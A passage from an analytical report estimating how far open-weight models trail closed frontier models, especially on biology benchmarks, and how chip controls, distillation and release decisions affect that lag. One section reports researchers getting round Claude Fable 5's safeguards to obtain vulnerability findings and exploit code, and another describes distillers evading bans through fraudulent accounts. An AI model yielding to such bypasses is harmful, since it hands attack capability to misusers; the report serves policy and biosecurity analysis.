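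The cut may not be permanent either. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could train the model on similar material, and the 81% score doesn't show how difficult that would be.

One company's restraint also achieves less when other developers release models with similar skills. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, scored 85.7% on the same test. A malicious user could choose it instead of K3.1 Pro, so Moonshot's decision kept the best score available to that user only 4.8 points lower than it would otherwise have been.

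## Biological capability: what the tests show about the lag

None of the main evaluators appears to have published an estimate, in months, of the lag in biology. The next best evidence is how closed and open-weight models score on the same biology tests, where the lag depends on the kind of knowledge tested. On routine laboratory methods, an open-weight model overtook the best-scoring closed model within about three months. On rare specialist knowledge, the best open-weight model in the comparison was at least seven and a half months behind.

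### Published figures that come close

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models around four months ahead of open-weight ones. That figure probably describes general ability rather than biological capability, even though SecureBio is a non-profit that builds many of the tests in this field. It equals Epoch AI's average for general ability in early 2026, and SecureBio mentions it in passing in a post about refusals.

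SaferAI, another non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That article, which takes the finding from TechCrunch, gives no scores, description of the biology tasks or exact number of months. It is also unclear whether the few months count back from the release of GLM-5.2 or from that of GPT-5.5, which came out about two months earlier. In the second case, GLM-5.2 would match closed models from a few months before GPT-5.5, and the lag would be about two months longer.

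The government institutes have estimated the lag for skills other than biology. UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months is for cyber skills. CAISI estimated the lag for GLM-5.2's general and cyber abilities. It also asked the model sensitive biology questions, but that test scores how fully a model complies and how much detail it gives, not whether its answers are right, so it can't show which closed model GLM-5.2 equals in biology.

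Chinese evaluators haven't measured the lag either. Shanghai AI Lab (2025) sorted models into green, yellow and red zones of rising risk and could not rule out that most of them were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. These zones are too broad to measure a lag, since models can improve for a year and stay in the same zone.

SecureBio probably has the data to measure the lag in biology. Its post *Introducing SecureBio’s ‘Trends in Biology’ AI Benchmarks Dashboard* describes a public collection of scores covering more than three years and nine companies, with every model run in the same configuration. The dashboard includes a Bio Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as the ECI. Such an index would make a biology lag as easy to estimate as a general one, but the announcement doesn't state one.

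### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known biology test for language models is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025. It tests knowledge of how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. The original version has 322 questions, many with images. SecureBio says the questions focus on methods that could be misused but leave out overtly hazardous material.

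*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the experts on the same questions.

These scores look low because the marking is strict. In the format SecureBio recommends, each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select every correct one and no others. Random guessing would succeed on about 6% of questions with four statements and 0.1% of those with ten. If a test-taker judges each statement correctly with probability p, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting a question with n statements right is

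p^n.

If every question had six statements and the judgements were independent, the experts' score of 22.1% would correspond to judging 78% of statements correctly, and o3's 43.8% to judging 87% correctly. The real questions don't meet either assumption, so these figures are only illustrations, but they show that o3 could double the experts' score without being twice as reliable on each statement.

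Open-weight models outscored the experts early. eWeek lists DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, at 38.6%, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro at 37.6%. R1 can't read images, so its score presumably covers only the text questions and isn't strictly comparable with the others, but it is well above the experts' score. If outscoring virologists on this test were enough to make a model dangerous, the preparation window would have closed by January 2025, three months before the test was published.

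It is harder to say when an open-weight model first reached o3's level. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 open-weight models, including the American company's own model, Beam. Reflection AI used the 107 text questions from a newer version of VCT, on which experts scored 21.1%. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 50.5%, and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, released four days later, scored 52%.

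In Justen's 2025 study, *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, o3 scored about twice as high as the experts on the original text questions, which suggests a score in the low forties. Open-weight models had therefore almost certainly reached o3's level by April 2026, a year after its release. They probably reached it sooner, because both models scored well above o3's estimated score and Reflection AI tested no Chinese models from 2025. On the ECI, an open-weight model first passed o3 in January 2026.

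GLM-5.2 had the highest text score of the 13 models, at 56.4%. SecureBio measured 52.0% for GPT-5.5, but on the full test, which includes images, so comparing the two scores doesn't show that GLM-5.2 was ahead.

VCT also gives only a coarse measure of the lag in months. The best closed score rose from 43.8% to 52.0% between o3 and GPT-5.5, or about 0.7 points a month. One question out of 107 is worth 0.9 points, so if scores on the text questions rise at a similar pace, a difference of five questions would look like seven months of progress.

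### Closed and open-weight scores on the same tests

Three other SecureBio tests, all text-only with private questions, allow a closer comparison. SecureBio ran them on GPT-5.5 in April 2026, shortly before the model's release, and compared it with earlier closed models. Reflection AI ran the same tests on its 13 open-weight models for its November report.

The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers everyday laboratory methods. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with viruses that biosecurity experts consider especially open to misuse. World-Class Biology (WCB) requires written answers to problems that only a few specialists could solve.

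| Test | Expert reference score | Best closed score reported by SecureBio | Best open-weight score reported by Reflection AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT, 200 questions | 33% | GPT-5.5, 56.2% | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
| HPCT, 100 questions | 31% | GPT-5.5, 64.7% | Beam, 61.0% |
| WCB, 96 questions | 14% | GPT-5.2 Pro, 63.2% of questions answered | Kimi K3, 47.9% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest MBCT score of any closed model that answered at least half the questions. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published 95 days after GPT-5.5's release, beat that score. None of the older open-weight models in Reflection AI's comparison did. The lag on routine laboratory knowledge was therefore about three months or less, with Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, as a possible exception. It did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, but it refused more than half of the test's questions, and those it answered may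 have been easier.

WCB gives a much longer lag. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025, 228 days before Kimi K3's weights came out. GPT-5.2 Pro declined about 16% of the questions, but even counting all of those as wrong, it scored about 53%, five percentage points above Kimi K3. Kimi K3 was therefore at least seven and a half months behind when it came out. None of the other open-weight models did better than Kimi K3, though Reflection AI did not test Kimi K3.1 Pro.

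HPCT is the test closest to the misuse that worries biosecurity specialists, and it is the hardest to interpret. Beam trailed GPT-5.5 by 3.7 points, or about four questions, more than six months after GPT-5.5's release. But SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April, and Reflection AI used a version of the test from July 2026, so the questions may have changed and the scores may not be directly comparable.

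Other differences between the two sets of results could change these lags. SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 at least ten times on each test, while Reflection AI ran each model three times and capped the length of its output. Reflection AI also marked WCB with a jury of three open-weight models, which may have been stricter or more lenient than SecureBio's marking. Reflection AI also benefits from high scores for other open-weight models, because it argues that Beam adds little risk when those models are just as capable. That would be more reason to doubt the short lag on MBCT than the long one on WCB.

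Even so, the direction of the results is plausible. Private tests of unfamiliar problems also showed longer lags than popular public tests did. Textbooks and published methods cover routine laboratory work well, and any developer can train a model on them. Less rare specialist knowledge is published, and a larger company may be better able to find it or pay experts for it.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

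Most biology tests can no longer measure the lag because every strong model does well on them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that two of the three main question sets AI companies use to assess biological risk were largely saturated, with VCT the exception. On most such tests, models had gone from below expert level in early 2023 to near-perfect scores.

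In CAISI's July assessment, DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored 90.4% on GPQA-Diamond, which is partly about biology, and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%, with standard errors of about two points. The scores were close, although CAISI had put V4 Pro eight months behind overall.

The same is true of some practical tasks. Reflection AI gave its 13 models a computer-based DNA design task with ten cases. Eleven solved every case at least once in three attempts, and three solved every case on all three attempts.

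A saturated test can also make the lag look too long. Suppose closed models first reached full marks in 2024 and an open-weight model does so in 2026. The backward-looking lag is two years, but only for a level of skill that stopped being of interest long ago. The open-weight model may be close to the frontier on all harder tasks.

GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI's set of 129 research problems in computational biology, most of them hidden, is at the other extreme. Each problem requires a chain of decisions, and a plausible mistake at one step invalidates everything after it. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passed only 28.7% of the problems at its highest reasoning setting and that GLM-5.2 ranked very low. OpenAI built the test and makes the top-scoring model, although it gave Artificial Analysis 50 of the problems for independent scoring. The result suggests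 that open-weight models trail badly on long analyses, but there are too few past results to estimate the lag in months.

The same newsletter describes a study in which RAND, an American research institute, tested seven AI agents on choosing and operating specialised biological software. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from April 2026, was the most successful. This is only weak evidence against a lag, because Anthropic's models refused most of the tasks and Grok often failed because of a misunderstanding that a human user could have cleared up. The frontier models chose the right tool about 80% of the time but, like the models on GeneBench-Pro, did much worse when they had to link several choices into a complete piece of work.

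### A proxy based on safeguard decisions

The developers' own judgements offer another way to estimate the window. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as highly capable in biology when it released GPT-5 that August. Both companies acted as a precaution, without having shown that their models gave such people real help.

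The proxy is how long it took an open-weight model to get a higher score on the ECI. The table uses the scores behind Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026, which differ slightly from the September scores given earlier. It also includes later Claude models that Anthropic released under the same level of safeguards.

| Closed model | ECI (90% interval) | First open-weight model with a higher score | ECI (90% interval) | Days |
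|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 143.4 (140.4–150.4) | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 25 July 2025 | 145.8 (142.3–153.0) | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August 2025 | 144.7 (141.7–151.0) | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 25 July 2025 | 145.8 (142.3–153.0) | already ahead |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 150.0 (146.4–157.6) | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 151.6 (148.4–159.3) | 256 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | 147.2 (144.4–153.6) | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 148.2 (145.1–154.6) | 120 |
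| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 149.9 (147.3–157.3) | GLM-5.1, 7 April 2026 | 149.9 (147.6–157.1) | 134 |

The window was two months for Opus 4 and more than eight for GPT-5. Most of the difference is because GPT-5 set a new record on the ECI, whereas Opus 4 was four points below o3, which OpenAI had released five weeks earlier. Counting from o3's release, closed models had been at or above Opus 4's level for at least 100 days when Qwen3-235B Thinking arrived.

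That comparison also shows a problem with the proxy. OpenAI had judged o3 below its threshold for high biological capability, even though o3 scored higher than Opus 4 on the ECI. Either the two companies set different thresholds or Opus 4 was better at biology than its general score suggests. SecureBio's results give some support to the second explanation, since Opus 4 did very well on the MBCT questions it answered.

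The uncertainty intervals around the scores are wide enough to change the estimated windows. An updated DeepSeek-R1 came out six days after Opus 4 and scored 142.2, which was 1.2 points lower. Counting that as a tie would shorten Opus 4's window from 64 days to six. GLM-5.1 scored less than a tenth of a point below GPT-5, and counting that as a tie would shorten GPT-5's window from 256 days to 243. The overlap between the intervals overstates the doubt somewhat, because scores tend to rise and fall together when Epoch AI refits the index. Even so, a window that can change this much over 1.2 points is a weak basis for planning.

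A model's general score can overstate or understate its ability in biology. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 are within about a point of each other on the ECI, but Kimi K3 scored three points higher on MBCT and five points lower on WCB. GPT-5.2 Pro's ECI is four points lower than GPT-5.5's, but it scored ten points higher on WCB, counting only the questions it answered. Among open-weight models, GLM-5.2 beat Kimi K3 by six points on the virology questions despite being weaker overall.

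Developers can deliberately widen these differences. A company could cut virology from a model's training, as Moonshot did with cyberattacks, or add more of it, and either decision would barely change the model's ECI score.

The eight-month GPT-5 window is the more useful of the two main cases, because GPT-5 was at the frontier when OpenAI decided to protect it. It is also close to the lag on WCB. For routine laboratory knowledge, the shorter windows in the table are better estimates.

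### From test scores to laboratory work

All these results measure how well a model answers questions. Uplift depends on what a person can do with the answers, and the tests leave out most of what makes laboratory work difficult. A novice has to handle the equipment, notice when something has gone wrong, describe the problem well enough to get useful advice, and recognise when the model's answer is wrong. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists a better understanding of how AI progress translates into actual risk as work still to be done.

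Even on written questions, people don't get the full benefit of a model's knowledge. In a trial that covered eight sets of biology questions, novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without access (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with access also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But they did worse than the models did alone.

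The benefit was much smaller in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on a series of tasks that together resembled work with viruses. Those with models did about 1.42 times as well on a typical task, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could plausibly range from about a quarter worse to more than twice as good. The clearest sign of help was in growing cells, and participants with models tended to get further through the tasks even when they didn't finish.

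A smaller trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) also found no significant effect, but it had only ten participants. The models may still have helped in both trials, since even a trial of 153 people can miss a moderate improvement, especially if few people in either group succeed. But the two trials make it unlikely that mid-2025 models turned ordinary novices into competent laboratory workers, although their VCT scores alone might have suggested they did.

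In the newest trial, Reflection AI gave 20 people with no scientific education five hours to write a laboratory plan for making a dangerous virus. Ten used Kimi K3 and ten used an early version of Beam, both open-weight models. Nobody did any laboratory work. A specialist marked the plans and gave 17 of the 20 a zero. The average score was 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam, but one participant's score of 56 made up 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total.

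Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial can't establish that because it had no comparison group working without a model. It does show that most novices made little or no progress with either model in five hours. The person who scored 56 still matters, because misuse doesn't require the typical novice to succeed. With one high score among ten people, the share of novices who could do that well with Kimi K3 is very uncertain. The score was also for a plan on paper, which might have failed in a laboratory.

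People with training may gain more. Anthropic tested 33 biologists with doctorates on planning exercises in 2026, and those with access to its models scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet. The assessors did not consider even the best plans fully workable. No laboratory trial with experienced participants seems to have been published, although they are the people most likely to turn a model's advice into results.

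No laboratory trial compares closed models with the open-weight models that followed them, so none measures the lag in real uplift. The trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues tested closed models from mid-2025 and published their results in February 2026. By then Kimi K2.5 had passed o3 on the ECI, and anyone could download a model with roughly the general ability of those in the trial.

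## Whether Western restrictions and Chinese decisions lengthen the lag

Chip controls probably do more than any other Western restriction to keep open-weight models behind, but they seem to have kept the lag roughly steady rather than lengthened it. Measures against distillation raise its cost but don't stop it. Chinese decisions could change the lag faster. For example, if Moonshot had kept the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro private, the lag in early December 2026 could have been almost twice as long.

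### What the chip controls limit

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chipmaking equipment and the most powerful chips for training language models, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues explain in *Beyond DeepSeek*. Chow (2026) reports in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts then put the American lead at three years or more. The lead has since shrunk to months, so the controls didn't stop Chinese developers from narrowing it. The controls may still have slowed those developers, since nobody knows how fast they would have moved with all the chips they wanted.

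Chinese developers have less computing power, or compute, than Western ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Some of that difference probably reflects how much money the companies had, not just which chips they could buy. Epoch AI also estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and gives a speculative figure ten times as high for OpenAI's o1. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so a shortage slows research as well as limiting the size of the final model.

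Chinese developers can get around the controls by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or using Chinese ones. Since 2024, US investigators have been looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, as part of a wider inquiry into suspected diversion to China. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) also describes a new rule aimed at renting, which restricts American exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing capacity to companies from countries under US arms embargoes, including China. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). That is too recent for it to have affected any published estimate of the lag.

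Chinese chips are only a partial substitute so far. DeepSeek uses Huawei's chips to run V4 for its users, but Lawfare notes that they perform worse than Nvidia's best and that Chinese firms can't make as many. Most of Huawei's past chip production took place in Taiwan, in violation of sanctions.

### Why a large deficit can leave the lag steady

A company with a tenth of its rival's compute doesn't fall further behind each year, as long as it keeps a tenth. Better training methods make any fixed level of ability cheaper to reach, and the company's own supply of chips grows too. Suppose the leader has k times the follower's compute, and better methods and extra chips together multiply what each can achieve by g every year. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

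log k / log g years.

If k and g are both 10, the lag is one year, and it stays there while both companies grow at the same pace. If tighter controls doubled the deficit to 20, the lag would grow by a little under four months. If progress instead sped up to 25-fold a year, a tenfold deficit would mean a lag of under nine months. The growth rates are invented, but the formula shows how chip controls could be holding Chinese developers back even while the lag stays the same or shrinks.

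Epoch AI gives much the same explanation for the real lag, though only as a weak guess. It thinks the overall compute gap between American and Chinese companies hasn't changed much, and that the gap in ability has stayed fairly constant as a result. The evidence is mixed, because the gap in training compute has grown somewhat and the best models aren't always the ones trained with the most compute.

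The formula also assumes that both companies use their chips equally well. A follower could do better, since a company short of chips has more reason to find methods that save compute. Moonshot says that Kimi K3's design and training turn compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's did. But American companies improve their methods too, and they can read whatever Chinese developers publish. Epoch AI expects richer companies to have the advantage in new ideas, because they can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

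Copying helps followers more, but it takes time. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. A company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would still need to train a model with it. If that took three months, the lag would be at least three months unless the company already had something similar under way.

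Chip controls may hold back Chinese models but also encourage Chinese companies to publish their weights for anyone to download. Moonshot had so little capacity when it launched Kimi K3 that it paused new subscriptions, according to thezvi's *On Kimi K3*. A company that can't serve all its customers gives up less revenue by letting other companies host its model. Dean Ball, a former White House official who now works at OpenAI, suggests that China's open-weight strategy is partly an unintended result of the controls, though he thinks Beijing's failure to see the risks matters much more.

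### How much distillation shortens the lag

A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers avoids much of the work of finding out how to get good answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to store the answer to one expensive query and train on it repeatedly.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. They warned that relying too much on this kind of training, known as distillation, could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

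Distillation transfers some skills better than others. DeepSeek used R1 to train several smaller Qwen models, whose scores Epoch AI compares with R1's own:

| Model | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 83.9% | 33.8% |

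The smallest model kept most of R1's skill at mathematics but less than half of its science score. Epoch AI concludes that distillation can save much compute on a narrow skill, and that across a broad range of skills it may save several times as much compute as it uses. It doubts that the saving is large enough to cancel a tenfold deficit. In the invented example, a threefold saving would cut the lag from 12 months to about six.

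The US government thinks distillation matters a great deal. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies' advisory lists the American models each company used and estimates that the six extracted billions of tokens. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also say the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but present no direct evidence of this.

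Release dates limit how much some of this distillation can have contributed. The agencies say Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But the public had access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks before Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so Fable's answers can have affected only the last stage of training. The advisory also links DeepSeek's campaign to V3 and R1, but most of the American models it lists for DeepSeek came out after both.

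When American officials raised distillation in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. China's embassy had called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Distillation is legal and common elsewhere, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

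An American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up so much. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the answer, but the technical evidence fits the second view better. To reason well on many kinds of task, a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own trial and error. Training on another model's stored answers can't fully replace that.

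A rough comparison for Kimi K3 also suggests that distillation has a moderate effect. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the model's pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from huge amounts of text, about eight months behind the frontier. thezvi's median estimate for the whole model was six months, with later training closer to the frontier partly because of distillation. If distillation explained that entire difference, it would have shortened the lag by about two months, and the effect could be larger if Moonshot also used American models' output in pretraining.

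### Whether bans and output limits can stop it

Developers can ban accounts that appear to be collecting training data, but the people running those accounts have found ways to look like ordinary users. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The September advisory also describes resellers that offer cheap access to American models and hide their customers' identities. MiniMax reportedly redirected its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

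Blocking most of the traffic may not be enough either. MiniMax alone allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If Anthropic had blocked 90% of them, at least a million would have remained, more than the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. A general-purpose model might need more, but the comparison suggests that defences have to block nearly all such exchanges to make a large difference.

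The agencies also recommend giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. If the distillers knew, they could switch accounts. A developer could, for instance, reduce the depth of the model's reasoning or vary its style. But a large business customer or an outside evaluator can look much like a distiller, and secret limits would make honest users doubt the answers they pay for. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic withdrew covert limits on Fable 5's capabilities in June after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

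Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). There is little sign of that yet. According to the Chinese commentator 佘, American companies had strengthened their defences before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. That model still had a shorter lag at release than K3. Bans and output limits probably make distillation slower and more expensive, but nobody has published evidence that they have lengthened the lag.

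### Models that outsiders can't use

A developer can prevent distillation much more reliably by keeping a model private or offering it only to a few trusted customers. Competitors then can't collect the model's answers, and malicious users can't use it. But the developer gives up most of the model's revenue, so few companies are likely to withhold their best model for long.

When Western developers withhold a model, the true lag is longer than the one measured from public release dates. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, who cautions that the model may have changed before its limited release on 7 April. Fable 5, which has about the same general ability, became publicly available on 9 June. An open-weight model that matched it on 9 December would be six months behind Fable 5's public release, but nine and a half months behind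 the date Anthropic's staff first had a model of that level.

A limited release can therefore make Chinese models look closer than they are. scaling01 argued that Kimi K3 appeared to be catching up in July because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models while the legal position was uncertain. Anthropic did release Fable 5.1 about six weeks later, but that alone doesn't show the model was ready in July.

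Chinese companies may be withholding models too. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, says it is quite possible that China has very good private models. If so, American companies lead Chinese ones by less than it appears, although the lag of the models anyone can download is unchanged.

### How Claude Fable 5 went offline in June 2026

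The US government has also briefly cut off access to closed models. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, an export control directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the directive the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

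The directive didn't ban Americans from using Fable 5, but Anthropic shut the model down for everyone because the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its older models stayed available.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration. If that is right, foreign users could already get the capabilities that prompted the shutdown from a Chinese model.

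The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic promised in return to search for and fix security problems, tell the government about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but leads to more refusals of harmless requests.

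The shutdown lasted less than three weeks and probably had little effect on the lag. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 15 days after Fable 5 returned. A longer ban would have cut off one source of training data, but American customers would have lost the model too unless Anthropic had found a way to verify nationality.

### Chinese decisions to keep models closed

The open-weight lag depends on what companies release as well as what they can build. If the leading Chinese developers kept their next models closed, the lag would grow by a day every day, however good those models were.

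One company's decision not to publish a model's weights could lengthen the lag considerably. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by Raschka's measure, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. If Moonshot had sold access to K3.1 Pro without publishing the weights, the open-weight lag that day could have been as long as 177 days, or shorter if another open-weight model ranked between the two.

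Alibaba has already switched back and forth between open and closed releases. Epoch AI says the company has published most of its models since mid-2024 but kept its best ones closed. thezvi thinks the closed models failed commercially because they weren't good enough to compete with American ones. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, then kept Qwen4-Max closed in November. If companies close their models once the models are good enough to sell, the open-weight lag could stop shrinking just as Chinese developers get close to the frontier.

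Competition can instead push companies to publish their weights. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek's success as a reason. Moonshot may face pressure both to publish its weights and to withhold them. It built its reputation on open weights, but it has reportedly told investors that it plans to list in Hong Kong, and shareholders might prefer it to charge for exclusive access.

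The Chinese government could affect every company at once. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. As drafted, the controls would therefore do more to encourage open releases than to discourage them.

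But the exemption may not protect future models, because a new model isn't public until its developer publishes the weights. The developer might therefore need a licence first. A month-long review would add a month to that model's lag, and a refusal would add much more. The draft also doesn't cover access through websites, apps and APIs, which could make it easier to sell a closed model abroad than to publish an open one. The effect will depend on the final text and how officials apply it.

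Beijing has reasons to keep supporting open weights for now, because they spread Chinese technology abroad and win goodwill while Chinese models are still behind. thezvi expects the government to continue for as long as it can, but to impose strict controls quickly if it decides a model is too dangerous. Such controls would lengthen the lag without any Western action, at least until American or other developers published models as strong as those Beijing had held back.

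### Forecasts of the forward-looking lag

In July 2026 scaling01 forecast when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview by extending straight lines through earlier Chinese models' ECI scores. Mythos Preview had no official ECI score, so scaling01 estimated it at 161.

| Trend used | Forecast date of match | Months after Mythos Preview (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models from any developer | 7 March 2027 | 11.0 (8.7 to 14.4) |
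| Moonshot only | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 (7.1 to 10.6) |
| Z.ai only | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 (6.6 to 12.5) |

Even the shorter forecasts were well above the four to five months that scaling01 found for Kimi K3's backward-looking lag. One reason is that the backward-looking lag depends on the leader's rate of progress, while the forecasts depend on the follower's. An 8-point ECI gap is 5.3 months of progress for a leader gaining 18.1 points a year, scaling01's figure for Anthropic without Mythos Preview, but seven months for a follower gaining 13.8 points a year, the figure for Moonshot.

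K3.1 Pro may have matched Mythos Preview sooner than scaling01 expected. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model was level with Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Fable 5.1's predecessor, Fable 5, scores 160 on the ECI, only a point below the estimate for Mythos Preview. If K3.1 Pro does as well on the ECI as on the Progress Index, it matched Mythos Preview in general ability after about seven months, near the short end of the forecasts. But a model can do much better on one composite index than on another, so the Progress Index result may not carry over to the ECI.

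Forecasts for a single skill can differ from this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Kimi K3 came out ten weeks later, and Axios cited it as a sign of how quickly such a lead can shrink, but K3 turned out to be weak at cyberattacks. GLM-5.3 was a better test of Amodei's estimate. China took less time than he suggested to come close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, but GLM-5.3 did not come close in overall cyber skill.

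The choice of index matters even more over longer periods. scaling01 extended the trends on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, but on the ECI the trend lines never cross. scaling01 trusts the ECI more because the Intelligence Index gives 58% of its weight to agentic work and short coding problems and does not adjust for how hard or informative each benchmark is. The overtaking forecast also assumes that Chinese developers will keep up their pace once they have no leader to copy, which seems unlikely.

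Epoch AI expects the gap between American and Chinese companies to narrow little before 2028 or 2029, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production quickly. The gap could widen if American companies' enormous new data centres increase their compute advantage, or if those companies use their best models to speed up their own research. After that, Epoch AI is much less certain, because China may produce far more of its own chips.

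Progress may also come in jumps, which a linear trend would not predict. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which a closed developer makes an advance and others then work out how to copy it. A forecast made just before such an advance will underestimate how long others take to match the new model, as estimates of the cyber lag did before Mythos Preview.

A reasonable forecast is that a new frontier model in 2027 will stay ahead of open-weight models in general ability for seven to nine months, assuming Chinese companies keep publishing their best weights. o1, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro kept their leads for about that long, and the forecasts based on Moonshot and Z.ai alone fall in the same range. The forecast is less certain for biology, because a developer can strengthen or weaken a model's biological knowledge without changing its general score much.

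## What a delay of some months can buy against biological misuse

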